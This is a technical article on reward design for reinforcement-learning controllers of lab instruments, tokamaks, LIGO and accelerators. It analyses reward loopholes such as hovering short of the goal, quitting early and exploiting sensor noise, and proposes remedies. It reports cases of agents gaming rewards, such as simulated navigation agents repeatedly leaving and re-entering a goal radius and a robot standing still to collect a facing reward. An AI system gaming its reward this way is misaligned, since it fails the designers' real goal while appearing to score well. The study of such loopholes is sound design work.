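The weights in the square brackets add up to 1, so the bracket is a weighted average of the later image differences. A controller can raise its return only by reducing these differences further or sooner. Alternating between a good image and a bad one therefore earns less than staying at the good one, so the controller can't exploit this formula the way the circling bicycle exploited its reward.

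However, the incentive to hurry is weak. Suppose the image difference falls in equal steps from 10 to 1, and γ is 0.99. A controller earns about 8.8 if it takes five steps and about 7.1 if it takes 50. A controller may also earn more by delaying its success. If the success threshold is 1, it might have a choice between finishing immediately with a difference of 1 and spending one more step at 1.1 before finishing at 0.2. The weighted average of the differences is 1 in the first case and about 0.21 in the second, so the slower run earns more.

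Burkhardt and colleagues wanted the fewest possible steps. A step penalty would favour finishing immediately, but their progress reward trades some speed for a better image. This loophole follows from the formula, and they do not report a controller that used it. To use it, a controller would also have to detect from a noisy image that a much better one is within reach, which is hard. A designer who cares only about speed could use the step penalty as the base reward and add the image difference as a proper potential-based term, including γ and setting the final potential to zero.

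### Can the crystal reward be exploited?

Oppliger and colleagues divided their progress reward for crystals by the starting angle and by √t, where t is the step number, and added 100 for success within 50 steps. Without the √t, the sum of the progress rewards would telescope at γ = 1. With it, an approach adds more reward than an equal retreat later removes.

If a crystal starts 45° from its target and swings between 45° and 35° for all 50 steps, its first move adds 100 × 10/45 = 22.2 to the reward and the move back subtracts 22.2/√2 = 15.7, a net gain of 6.5. Later swings add less because √t changes more slowly. The episode total is about 12 without discounting and about 12.5 with the training discount factor of 0.99. These figures are calculated from the published formula, and Oppliger and colleagues report no such exploit.

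Success earns far more than swinging. Four moves of 10° bring the crystal to 5°, which earns about 62 for progress plus the bonus of 100. Even a crystal that fails by moving to 35° and staying there earns 22.2, which is more than swinging earns. As with the lenses, the undiscounted progress reward depends on a weighted average of later distances. It equals 100 × (1 − A/d₀), where d_t is the angle after step t and A is the weighted average of d₁ to d_N. A crystal that never gets within 5° therefore earns less than 100, however it moves, while one that goes straight to its target earns more than 100 because it also receives the bonus.

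The √t factor does distort the comparison between other routes. Under a plain, undiscounted progress reward, a detour to resolve an ambiguous pattern would not reduce the total reward. Under this formula, turning 10° away and then back lowers it by 6.5 when the crystal starts at 45° and by 29 when it starts at 10°. The weighting also reduces the reward for progress made after the detour. The success bonus still strongly rewards finishing, but the best policy may explore less than it would without the √t factor.

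On real crystals, the policies trained by Oppliger and colleagues sometimes oscillated around a particular orientation or took an indirect path to the target. Training with a tolerance smaller than 5° also made oscillation around the target more likely. They do not attribute the oscillation to the reward, and errors that vary between policies or between views of a pattern are a better explanation. Alignments generally needed fewer steps when they averaged a policy's actions over rotated and mirrored versions of the same pattern, or averaged the actions of five separately trained policies. If the reward had favoured oscillation, all five policies would have had the same incentive to learn it, so averaging would have been less likely to help.

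A designer could remove the asymmetry by dropping the √t factor, including γ in the progress reward, and setting the final potential to zero. The bonus of 100 would then be the base reward. Discounting would still encourage speed, because at γ = 0.99 each step of delay reduces the value of the bonus by about 1%.

### Slow learning and faulty base rewards

Potential-based shaping can leave the best policy unchanged without helping the learner find it. In the maze that Trott and colleagues used, the longer route would still be the best policy under a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, but a learner could get stuck in the dead-end corridor. A potential based on the length of the open path would guide the learner around the walls, but the designer would need to know the maze.

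Evidence of faster learning on complex machines is also limited. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot, notes that most earlier tests used grid worlds or systems with few variables. Robotics researchers have mostly used direct shaping, which at every step rewards the current value of a quantity such as tracking accuracy, rather than its improvement.

Adding a potential-based term cannot fix a faulty base reward either, because it preserves that reward's best policy. If Randløv and Alstrøm had kept their original reward and added such a term, the difference in return between circling and reaching the goal would have stayed the same. To remove the incentive to circle, they would have had to drop the reward for approaching the goal or add a penalty for riding away.

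## When does it pay the controller to stop short of the goal or to fail early?

The circling bicycle kept collecting reward because nothing stopped it. On many instruments, an episode ends as soon as the controller succeeds or fails badly, and the controller receives no further rewards, positive or negative. If the later rewards would have been positive, the controller may do better by hovering (staying near the goal without entering it). If they would have been negative, it may do better by quitting (failing early to avoid them).

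### Hovering

Suppose a controller earns 1 for every step it spends near the goal, has 100 steps left, and discounts rewards by 0.99 per step. Staying there until time runs out is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 63

If entering the goal ends the episode and pays a terminal bonus of 50, success is the worse choice. In general, let r be the reward per step near the goal, n the number of steps left and B the bonus. Hovering to the end beats entering at once when

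r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) > B

A bonus of 70 would pass this test, but it would not make the controller hurry. The controller could hover for 99 steps and enter the goal on the last one, earning about 63 for hovering and 26 for the discounted bonus, or 89 in total. Putting off success by one step pays whenever

r > (1 − γ)B

so the bonus has to exceed 100 before entering at once is the best choice. Without discounting, waiting costs nothing and no bonus is large enough. This matters on an instrument with unreliable motors, where a controller that leaves success to the last step will sometimes miss it. A plain progress reward avoids the problem because it pays nothing for standing still.

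*SCoCaT* (2026), a study of spacecraft docking, proves that if the goal ends the episode and gives no reward, hovering for any positive reward is better than entering it, whatever the discount factor. Even when the goal keeps giving reward while the spacecraft occupies it, a safety rule can create an incentive to hover. The study's rule turns each violation of a limit into a probability that the episode ends, which is 0.3 per step for the limit on docking velocity. The reward for hovering was 0.99 times the reward for occupying the goal. If the goal gives 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, occupying it forever is worth 100 and hovering is worth 99, so the rewards alone favor occupying the goal. With a 0.3 chance of termination at every step in the goal, the value of occupying it falls to about 2.3, while hovering outside it is still worth 99.

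Controllers have hovered in practice, at least in simulated navigation. *OVRL-V2* (2023) describes agents that had to find the place shown in a picture. Within a certain radius of the goal, they earned reward for turning to face it. Turning away outside that radius brought no penalty, so, as with the bicycle, agents could undo their progress and be rewarded for it again. Instead of finishing the episode, some learned to enter the radius facing away from the goal, turn towards it, leave, turn round and enter again.

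It can be hard to tell whether a controller stops short of the goal because doing so earns the most reward or because it has not learned anything better. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), a robot has 100 steps to reach a position from which it can see an object it must inspect. It receives 10 for success, −10 for any other ending, −0.05 per step and a further reward for facing the object. The robot exploited this last reward by standing still facing the object. Without discounting, standing still for all 100 steps beats immediate success only if facing the object earns more than 0.25 per step on average. If it earns less, the robot has not learned the better behavior, and better training might fix this.

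A log in *RDA* also leaves it unclear whether the reward made an agent stop short of its goal. The simulated agent had to push a box to within 0.1 metres of a destination. As the box approached, the reward for stopping near the goal rose from 0.05 to 0.32 and the agent pushed less and less, but it never placed the box or earned the success reward. The reward may have led the agent to stop there, or the agent may have been unable to finish from its crouch. Comparing the return for stopping with the return for a successful placement would show whether the reward was at fault.

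### Quitting

Now suppose every step costs 1, a failure costs 10 and ends the episode, and the time limit is 30 steps. A controller that fails on its first step loses 11. One that searches for the goal until time runs out loses 30. With a cost of c per step, a failure penalty of F and n steps left, failing at once beats a fruitless search when

c + F < c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

or c + F < cn without discounting. In this example, quitting pays only while more than 11 steps remain, so the temptation is greatest at the start of an episode. A failure penalty of at least 29 would remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 25 would be enough.

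Even a perfect controller may get more reward by failing early if the goal is far away. Suppose the motorised stage has a limit switch beside its starting position, and hitting the switch counts as a failure. Reaching a target 10 moves away loses 10 points, which is slightly better than losing 11 by hitting the switch. If the target is 12 moves away and there is no bonus for reaching it, the best policy is to hit the switch.

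A large bonus makes success the best policy again, but an untrained controller may still learn to quit. If it finds the goal in only 5% of episodes, a bonus of 100 adds just 5 to its average return. That return is then about −25 per episode for searching, compared with −11 for failing at once. Searching is better only when the controller succeeds in roughly one episode in five, and a controller that has learned to quit rarely gets the practice it needs to reach that rate. Starting episodes close to the goal helps because it raises the success rate before the controller has learned to fail.

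*Imagined Potential Games* (2024) reports agents quitting early in simulations where they have to move around one another. When two agents meet in a single-file hallway, one must back away from its goal to let the other pass, and it loses reward as it does. If the penalty for a collision was too small, the agent collided to escape these losses. Too large a penalty kept the agent so far from the walls that it never entered the hallway. The researchers therefore also set a minimum reward of 0.01 for every step the agent stayed alive.

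A minimum reward of 0.01 per step removes the controller's incentive to quit early, but it also creates a small incentive to hover short of the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, collecting 0.01 forever is worth 1, so the reward for reaching the goal must be larger than 1. The minimum also hides differences between bad moves, since every move that would have scored less than 0.01 now scores the same.

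The stepwise penalties used for CERN's Proton Synchrotron could encourage a controller to quit if leaving the simulated range ended the episode. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* reports a penalty of 5 for moving a setting outside that range. If the episode ended there, a controller with little chance of success would do better to leave whenever it expected to lose more than 5 by continuing. If the episode continued, leaving would not stop the penalties. The controller receives a dummy observation identifying the out-of-range settings, which would help it return.

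### What happens after the end

Both loopholes arise because the learner treats everything after the end of an episode as worth zero, so whether ending the episode is attractive depends on the other rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. If all its rewards are negative, the agent takes any action that is certain to end its existence immediately, because every alternative is worth less than zero. It avoids such an action if its rewards are never negative.

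If the controller can end an episode early, subtracting 1 from every reward can change what it learns, because the subtraction penalises long episodes more than short ones. In episodes of fixed length, it is harmless because it lowers every return by the same amount.

Two tasks in *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small tests for learning algorithms, isolate this effect. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep moving until time runs out in the first task and end the episode early in the second. The tests were designed for imitation learning, in which a program infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. An algorithm that always infers negative rewards will do well on the second task and badly on the first. If researchers tested it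 only on tasks where finishing quickly is right, they would overestimate how well it works.

Designers can choose the sign of the reward based on whether episodes usually end in success or failure. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses negative rewards for a landing task, where the end of an episode generally means success. For the tokamak controllers, an early end meant failure. On DIII-D, training episodes ended early when the plasma strayed too far from its target, and each step before that earned a positive reward, so the controller had a reason to keep the plasma under control.

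Choosing the sign of the reward is not enough when an episode can end in either success or failure. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to prolong an episode survival bias and the tendency to end it early termination bias. In its experiments, a widely used imitation algorithm with an always-negative reward fails to learn when an episode can end in several ways. A step penalty is safest on tasks like Vasan and colleagues' robot tasks, where reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode before the time limit.

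A more general remedy is to give the state after the ending a reward of its own. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) does this in imitation learning, by treating the episode as if it continued forever in a final state with a learned reward. If the last step earns r and each later step would earn rₐ, the return from the last step is

r + γrₐ/(1 − γ)

A designer who writes the reward by hand can use the same formula. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1 per step, the controller would lose 1 on the step that fails and another 99 for the steps that never happen. This total of 100 equals the penalty for searching forever, so the controller would gain nothing by quitting. For a controller that receives 1 per step near the goal, the formula gives a total of 100 for entering it, which is also the bonus at which the controller no longer gains by delaying. Such large final rewards can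 be difficult to learn from. In the imitation experiments, using the formula directly was much less stable than letting the algorithm build up the value step by step.

### Coupling a laser into a fibre

Richtmann and colleagues trained directly on the optical table, so a loophole in the reward could have wasted days of work. Their reward has three parts, each scaled by an amplitude: A_g for reaching the goal, A_f for losing the light, and A_s, set to 10, for the small rewards on all other steps. Over an episode of 30 actions, the step rewards can total at most A_s, or a third of a point per step. To keep the controller from gaining more by hovering short of the goal than by reaching it, or by failing early than by continuing, they required both A_g and A_f to be at least as large as A_s.

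Hovering just below the goal for 30 steps therefore earns at most 10, or about 8.7 with the discount factor of 0.99, which is less than a goal reward of 10. Even if all the step rewards were negative, failing early would avoid at most 10 in negative reward, so a failure penalty with an amplitude of 10 would cancel the gain. The penalty applies only to lost light, though, and did not prevent damage to some mirror mounts during the experiment.

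The rule sets only a minimum for the goal reward, and a reward at that minimum could still encourage delay. If the goal reward were always exactly 10, a controller that succeeded at once would earn 10, while one that hovered for 29 steps at the highest step reward and succeeded on the thirtieth would earn about 15.9. This loophole follows from the rule alone, and a designer can close it without changing the step rewards. By the inequality for delay, a constant goal reward would have to exceed about 33 to make immediate success the best choice. A smaller reward could also work if it shrank quickly enough during the episode.

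The amplitudes also affect how much risk the controller takes. Suppose its next move will either reach the goal or lose the light, and the safe alternative is to hover for a return of 8.7. The table shows, for some illustrative amplitudes, how likely success must be before the move is worth trying.

| Goal reward | Failure penalty | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 93% |
| 10 | 100 | 99% |
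| 100 | 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 54% |

All four combinations satisfy the rule, but they would produce very different controllers. A high failure penalty with a low goal reward favours staying where the light is good enough, while a low penalty with a high reward favours bold moves, which lead to more frequent failures.

On the table itself, the risk of failure is higher when the power is low. According to the bell curve that Richtmann and colleagues fitted to the most sensitive motor, it takes more than four of the largest permitted moves in the wrong direction for the power to fall from 90% to 5%, but fewer than two for it to fall from 20% to 5%. A severe failure penalty would therefore mostly discourage large moves at low power, where the controller is furthest from the goal.

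The best amplitudes depend on how the motors behave, so they are hard to calculate. Richtmann and colleagues saved time by tuning A_f and A_g in a virtual testbed, a simulation of the experiment. A single run for the 90% goal took nearly four days on the real table, so trying each of the four combinations above once would have taken about two weeks. But the tuning is only as reliable as the testbed. If the simulated motors were more accurate than the real ones, the tuning would favour amplitudes that encourage too much risk on the real table.

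Controllers trained for the 90% goal usually reached it. Richtmann and colleagues report success rates of 90% and 86% in tests, with about 3% of episodes ending in failure. Most of the unsuccessful episodes therefore ran out of time. The controllers might have hovered in a few of these, but the motors' dead zones and imprecise moves could also explain them, and a controller that had learned to hover instead of finishing would have run out of time far more often. In the published version, Richtmann and colleagues add that the controllers reached the 90% goal faster than a human expert, which also suggests that they were not delaying success.

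### Raising the goal in stages

Training for the 90% goal took about five times as many actions as training for the 87% goal, and the smaller target explains much of the difference. The fitted curve peaks at about 92%, so the power stays above 87% while the most sensitive motor is within about 4,000 steps of its best position, and above 90% while it is within about 2,500. Both distances are smaller than the largest permitted move of 6,000 steps. With four motors to align, the region that counts as success is about six times smaller for the 90% goal.

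The same calculation suggests why it helped to raise the goal in stages. At 85%, where Richtmann and colleagues began, the successful region is about 13 times larger than at 90%. A controller that starts with the 90% goal seldom reaches it at first, so it learns mainly from the step rewards, which teach it to find a position with good light and stay there. With the easier goal, it learns much earlier that crossing the threshold earns more reward than staying just below it. By the time the goal reached 90%, the controller had already practised crossing lower thresholds.

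Each increase can also make the learner's stored rewards outdated, as the gradual schedule did on the tokamak. For example, when the goal rises from 85% to 87%, a power of 86% no longer earns the goal reward. Small increases limit this problem because each affects only a narrow range of powers.

Richtmann and colleagues later halved the training time by using CrossQ, an algorithm designed to learn from fewer steps. The CrossQ controller also coupled the light faster than their other controllers.

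## How should several requirements be combined into one reward?

On the optical table, the controller's success depended only on the light in the fibre, but many instruments have several requirements. A tokamak plasma needs the right current as well as the right shape, and a particle beam has to arrive narrow, well aimed and intact. The learning algorithm accepts only one number per step, so the designer has to combine the requirements into that number. The formula for combining them determines which requirement the controller favours when they conflict.

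The simplest mistake is to leave out a requirement. *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller that prepares a beam for injection into COSY, an accelerator in Germany. According to the paper, if the reward measured only how well the beam matched the desired parameters at the injection point, the controller could lose most of the beam and still get a good match from the remaining particles. The researchers therefore included the share of the beam that gets through in the reward.

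### Four rules for two scores

Suppose a controller has to focus a beam and keep its particles from hitting the wall (transmission). Each requirement has a score from 0 to 1, and the designer could combine the scores by taking their weighted sum, product or minimum. A fourth option is a threshold rule, which in this example sets the reward to the focus score if the transmission score is at least 0.3, and to the transmission score minus 0.3 otherwise. The weighted sum in the table gives each score a weight of one half.

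| Focus | Transmission | Weighted sum | Product | Minimum | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The controller in the first row focuses well but loses most of the beam. Only the weighted sum ranks it above the balanced controller in the second row. Raising the weight on transmission to 0.7 would reverse that ranking, but it would also give a reward of 0.66 to a controller that neglects focus, with a focus of 0.1 and a transmission of 0.9.

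The product penalizes neglect of one requirement more heavily, because halving one score cancels out a doubling of the other. Neglect can still earn a higher reward, though, since scores of 1 and 0.2 have a product of 0.2, which beats the balanced controller's 0.16. Under the minimum, a high score on one requirement never makes up for a low score on the other.

The last three rows show what an untrained controller can learn from each rule. Starting from 0.1 on both requirements, improving either one by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the weighted sum but only 0.01 to the product. The product's gain shrinks further with more requirements. With five scores of 0.1, doubling one raises the product only from 0.00001 to 0.00002. The minimum stays at 0.1 until every score improves, so the controller gets no extra reward for improving only one.

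Under the threshold rule, the reward depends only on transmission until transmission reaches the threshold, and only on focus above it. This suits a task in which one requirement has a clear acceptable level and exceeding it has little value.

Designers can also keep the sum and make one penalty very large. The cyclotron controller in *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* receives the sum of a beam-quality term, a penalty for heavy use of the trim coils (small correcting magnets) and a strong penalty for beam loss. The strong penalty makes it hard to offset a lost beam with gains elsewhere, but the other two terms can still offset each other. The success threshold applies to this total and was set for phase errors of about 1° and average coil use below 20%. A controller could therefore, in principle, pass with a somewhat larger phase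 error by using the coils less.

### The SmoothMax on the TCV tokamak

Tracey and colleagues used a rule that lies between the average and the minimum. For scores x₁ to xₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ, their SmoothMax is

S = [w₁x₁ exp(αx₁) + … + wₙxₙ exp(αxₙ)] / [w₁ exp(αx₁) + … + wₙ exp(αxₙ)]

This is an average in which each score's share of the weight depends on the score itself. With α at 0, it is the ordinary weighted average. With a negative α, low scores count for more, and below about −5, according to Tracey and colleagues, the result nearly equals the worst score. They advise against a positive α, which would emphasise the requirements the controller already meets. They use the formula first to merge related errors, such as those at different points on the plasma boundary, and then to merge the resulting components.

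With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, equal weights and an α of −5, the worse score counts about 55 times as much as the better one, and S is 0.114, compared with a plain average of 0.5. Raising the worse score to 0.2 nearly doubles S, to 0.221, but raising the better score from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers S to 0.110.

The reward falls because a higher score also gets a smaller share of the weight, which pulls the average towards the worse score. Differentiating the formula shows when this happens:

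∂S/∂xᵢ = pᵢ[1 + α(xᵢ − S)]

Here pᵢ, the share of the total weight that score i receives, is always positive. When α is negative, the expression in square brackets is negative if xᵢ exceeds the combined value S by more than 1/|α|, so improving that component reduces the reward. With an α of −5, that margin is 0.2. If the worse score stays at 0.1, raising the better one increases S only until the better score reaches about 0.36, where S peaks at 0.156.

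This loophole follows from the formula, and Tracey and colleagues report no controller that exploited it. But they warn that a strongly negative α removes the incentive to improve any component except the worst. The formula also implies that improving one of the other components can incur a small penalty.

A controller that can improve its worst component has little reason to use the loophole, because improving that component raises the reward much more. Tracey and colleagues also note that meeting one plasma requirement often helps to meet another. For example, placing an X-point accurately helps to get the boundary right. The risk is greatest when one component can't improve. If the worse score in the example above can't rise above 0.1, letting the better one fall from 1.0 to 0.36 raises the reward by about 40%.

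The failed snowflake policies on TCV may have been in this position, with the narrow X-point component stuck near zero. However, the lack of a useful learning signal alone could explain their failure.

The effect can be larger when many scores enter the formula. Suppose 31 of the 32 boundary points score 0.9 and the last one scores 0.1, again with equal weights and an α of −5. S is 0.39, but it drops to 0.33 if the 31 good points improve to 1.0. A real plasma boundary is smooth, so a single point is unlikely to stay far off while its neighbours are accurate, but a whole section might stay off while the rest of the boundary is accurate.

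A designer can avoid the reversal by keeping α between −1 and 0. Scores between 0 and 1 can't differ from their average by more than 1, so the condition is never met. The emphasis on the worst score is then much weaker, with S at 0.35 for scores of 0.9 and 0.1 when α is −1. Another option is a different soft minimum:

M = (1/α) ln{[w₁ exp(αx₁) + … + wₙ exp(αxₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)}

The slope of M with respect to each score is pᵢ, which is positive, so every improvement raises the reward. With an α of −5, raising the better score from 0.9 to 1.0 increases M only slightly, from 0.235 to 0.236.

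### Multiplying scores at LIGO

Three other projects combined their requirements in different ways and tested the resulting controllers on hardware. None compared its rule with another on the same instrument, so their results show that a rule can work but not that it is the best.

LIGO detects gravitational waves by comparing the lengths of two arms, each about 4 kilometres long, with laser light. A control system keeps the mirrors in the arms aligned as the ground shakes, mostly at frequencies below 3 Hz. The controller also passes sensor noise on to the mirrors, which can hide gravitational waves between 10 and 30 Hz. Keeping the mirrors steady conflicts with keeping this noise low, because stronger control holds the mirrors steadier but tends to inject more noise.

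Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a controller in simulation for the hardest of these alignment tasks, controlling the shared up-and-down tilt (pitch) of the arm mirrors. Their reward uses filters that each pick out one range of frequencies. One measures the slow pitch error, and others measure the control signal between 8 and 30 Hz. An S-shaped curve turns each filter's output into a score, which is 0.95 at the value chosen as good and 0.05 at the value chosen as bad. The researchers multiply the scores to get the reward at each step, and compare this to a soft version of the logical "and".

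When the reward is the product of the scores, a controller that holds the mirrors badly and has a pitch score of 0.05 gets a reward of only 0.05, even with a perfect noise score. It therefore can't earn a high reward by eliminating control noise in the easiest way, which is to stop controlling the mirrors.

Policies trained with reward terms for pitch error and for noise in the observation band did very well on both. However, some of them sent more energy into the mirrors at frequencies above that band, where no term penalised it. Buchli and colleagues discouraged this by adding another score for high frequencies, with more lenient limits. Combining the first two terms differently would not have fixed the problem, because neither covered those frequencies.

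On 5 December 2024, the resulting policy ran on the LIGO detector in Livingston, Louisiana, for more than ten minutes. The control signal between 10 and 30 Hz fell by a factor of more than 30, from 0.79 to 0.025 counts (the detector's internal units). The pitch error rose from 11.3 to 33 counts.

The designers had allowed for this threefold rise in pitch error. At their calibration of 2.5 nanoradians per count, 33 counts is about 82 nanoradians, which is below their limit of 250. They expected little benefit from going far below the limit, because offsets elsewhere in the detector already cause errors of that size. The reward reflects this. At the lowest noise level used in training, a steady error of 33 counts scores about 0.94 and one of 11.3 counts about 0.96, so matching the old controller's pitch error would have raised the reward by only about 2%.

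The reward for an earlier policy used a much stricter pitch score: 0.95 at 2 counts and 0.05 at 30. This score applied to the whole error signal instead of only its slow part. In August 2024 the policy ran for 55 minutes and reduced the control signal between 10 and 30 Hz by a factor of only about four. Its pitch error was 33.5 counts, no better than the later policy's. Buchli and colleagues also changed the policy network between the two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

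Above about 5 Hz, the new controller's output varied more over time than the old controller's, a side effect that none of the reward terms measured. Searches for gravitational waves work best when the background noise is steady. The variations are weak compared with the overall reduction in noise, but Buchli and colleagues say the variations might matter if the detector became more sensitive. They list reducing them as a goal for future policies.

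Before the LIGO tests, the researchers had tried the method on part of a smaller interferometer at Caltech, where the controller had to manage several signals at once. One SmoothMax combined three pitch-error scores with an α of −3, another combined three noise scores with an α of −1, and the reward was the product of the two. By the condition derived above, the first SmoothMax could penalise an improvement to a score that exceeded the combined value by more than 1/3, while the second could not penalise any improvement. Buchli and colleagues report no such behaviour.

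The Caltech test also showed how closely the results followed the quantities in the reward. The researchers scored pitch errors as the angles of the individual mirrors, and the policy reduced all of them compared with the existing controller. It did not reduce all of the same errors when they were expressed as sensor signals, which were not part of the reward.

### A threshold on the risk of losing the plasma

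For fusion, a tokamak needs high plasma pressure, but raising the pressure can trigger a tearing instability, in which magnetic surfaces inside the plasma break and reconnect. This can end the discharge abruptly in a disruption, which may damage the machine. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for DIII-D that adjusts the heating power and the plasma's shape. A neural network trained on past discharges predicts the pressure β and the likelihood T of a tearing instability 25 milliseconds ahead. The reward is

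R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where k is a threshold chosen by the designer. The pressure measure was around 2 in these experiments. With k at 0.5, a plasma with a pressure of 2 therefore earns 2 when T is 0.49 and −0.01 when T is 0.51. This drop makes staying below the threshold more important than raising the pressure.

A weighted sum such as β − λT would instead reward the controller for taking more risk whenever that raised the pressure enough. If λ were 0.5, for example, raising the pressure from 1.7 to 2.3 would increase the reward even if T rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

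The trained controller mostly did what the formula rewards. Seo and colleagues applied it to 1,000 plasma states drawn at random from past experiments and predicted the results. In these predictions, it reduced T in 98.6% of the states where T was above 0.5 and raised the pressure in 90.7% of the states where T was below 0.5.

On DIII-D, a conventional controller holding the pressure at 2.3 lost the plasma 3.1 seconds into the discharge. Another conventional discharge, at a pressure of 1.7, stayed stable. The learned controller with k at 0.5 kept the estimated T just below the threshold until the planned end, and its time-integrated pressure was higher than that of the stable conventional discharge.

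The rule gives no credit for extra safety below the threshold. At the same pressure, a plasma with a T of 0.49 earns as much as one with a T of 0.01. A controller therefore has an incentive to operate close to the threshold whenever that allows more pressure, which makes the choice of k important. Seo and colleagues compared three values on the tokamak, with one discharge each:

| Threshold k | Behaviour | Outcome |
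|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Kept T below 0.2 for the first 5 seconds | Disruption after an instability at 5.5 seconds |
| 0.5 | Acted before T reached the threshold | Stable to the planned end |
| 0.7 | Raised the pressure harder early on, after which T stayed around 0.7 | Stable to the planned end |

The strictest (lowest) threshold had the worst result, a disruption. As the instability approached, the controller commanded less heating power, but the power was already at a lower limit that the tokamak's control system enforced and that training had not included. A low threshold makes this more likely because the controller commands less power more often. The disruption therefore came from a mismatch between training and the tokamak, not from reward hacking. Seo and colleagues conclude that a moderate threshold works best, though three discharges are too few to establish the best value.

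Adishchev and colleagues cite three tokamak controllers from 2026, on DIII-D, EAST and EXL-50U. These control the plasma's shape or magnetic configuration, so they don't provide another test of this rule.

### Averaging the errors of an electron beam

The DESY controller that earned reward for reducing the logarithm of the beam error works on ARES, a linear accelerator in Hamburg. It adjusts five magnets to give an electron beam a chosen position and size on a screen. Position and size each have a horizontal and a vertical value, so there are four requirements. Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, tested this controller, whose reward starts from a weighted average E of the four errors. For each step, they calculate

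ln E_before − ln E_after

and double the result if it is negative. Because of the logarithm, halving the average error earns 0.69 whether it falls from 2,000 to 1,000 micrometres or from 40 to 20, so small corrections near the target are still worth making.

Averaging the errors lets the controller trade one requirement for another. With equal weights, a controller that goes from four errors of 100 micrometres to three of 0 and one of 200 halves the average and earns 0.69, although one error has doubled. But reducing any one error raises the reward even if the others are large, so the controller always has something to learn from.

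Taking the logarithm after the average also prevents a worse form of neglect. If the designer averaged the logarithms of the errors instead, errors of 1 and 1,000 micrometres would score better than two errors of 100 micrometres. The controller could keep earning reward by pushing one error closer to zero while ignoring the other. The logarithm of the average correctly ranks the two errors of 100 micrometres as better.

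The doubling prevents a controller from gaining reward by undoing and then repeating its own progress, as the circling bicycle did. If the average error goes from 100 to 200 micrometres and back, the controller loses 1.39 and regains only 0.69. The doubling also penalizes necessary detours more than a plain progress reward would.

In simulation, the policy's median final error over 300 trials was 4 micrometres. In 22 trials on the real accelerator, the final error was about 24 micrometres, close to the 20-micrometre accuracy of the screen. The policy beat Bayesian optimisation in 13 of the 22 trials, and the beam never ended up worse than it started. Each final error is an average over the four beam parameters, so it doesn't show whether the policy tended to neglect one of them.

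In rare cases, the policy made the magnet settings oscillate, and the beam swung around its target. Policies trained with other random seeds did the same, and Kaiser and colleagues don't know the cause. Oscillating earns less reward than settling on the target would. Each cycle loses reward if the average error rises and falls, and earns nothing if the beam swings between equal errors on either side of the target. The oscillation therefore looks like a failure of learning or of transfer to the real machine rather than a reward hack.

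## What goes wrong when a sensor, a classifier or a simulator supplies the reward?

Even when a reward formula combines several requirements well, its inputs are only proxies for the instrument's true state. A sensor measures one effect of that state, a classifier estimates it from an image, and a simulator calculates it from a model. A controller may therefore learn to raise any of these values without improving that state.

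In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real robot arm to drape a cloth smoothly over a box. For comparison with their own method, they trained one policy that observed only the position of the robot's hand and earned more reward the closer the hand was to a goal position. The hand moved to the goal in a straight line, which raised the reward, but the task failed because no straight path can drape the cloth. The position reading was accurate but contained no information about the cloth.

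### Readings that rise by themselves

A light detector's reading m is roughly

m = g × s + b + ε

where s is the light the designer cares about, g is the detector's sensitivity, b is stray light and ε is random noise. A controller can raise m without raising s, for example by tilting a mirror so that a reflection reaches the detector. The sensitivity may also drift as the equipment warms up, which rewards whatever the controller happens to be doing at the time. Saturation, where the signal exceeds the highest value the detector can record, causes errors of another kind. An overexposed camera image looks perfectly even, so a reward for an even beam could favour making the beam too bright.

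A controller can exploit sensor noise by waiting for a reading that happens to be high. Suppose an episode succeeds as soon as the reading reaches 90%, and the sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A controller that holds the true value at 88% has a 16% chance of passing at each reading, and an 82% chance of passing at least once in ten. Requiring a second reading above 90% to confirm each success would cut the chance over ten attempts to about 22%.

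### Counting photons from a satellite

*Autonomous Optical Alignment of Satellite-Based Entanglement Sources using Reinforcement Learning* (Gajewski, Okuła and colleagues, 2026) uses a photon count as the reward signal. The source sends laser light through a crystal that splits some photons into entangled pairs, whose linked properties can be used for secure communication. Vibration and temperature changes in orbit can misalign the optical fibres that carry the photons. In a simulation, the controller moves one fibre relative to another and observes its recent positions and count rates.

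The reward for a step is b − p, where p is a small step penalty and b is a bonus for a rise in the count rate c:

b = b₀ × max(0, ⌊(c_after − c_before)/s⌋)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The unit s is one-twentieth of the expected maximum count rate, so a rise of 12% of that maximum gives two bonuses of b₀ and a rise of 4% gives none. A fall of any size brings only the step penalty.

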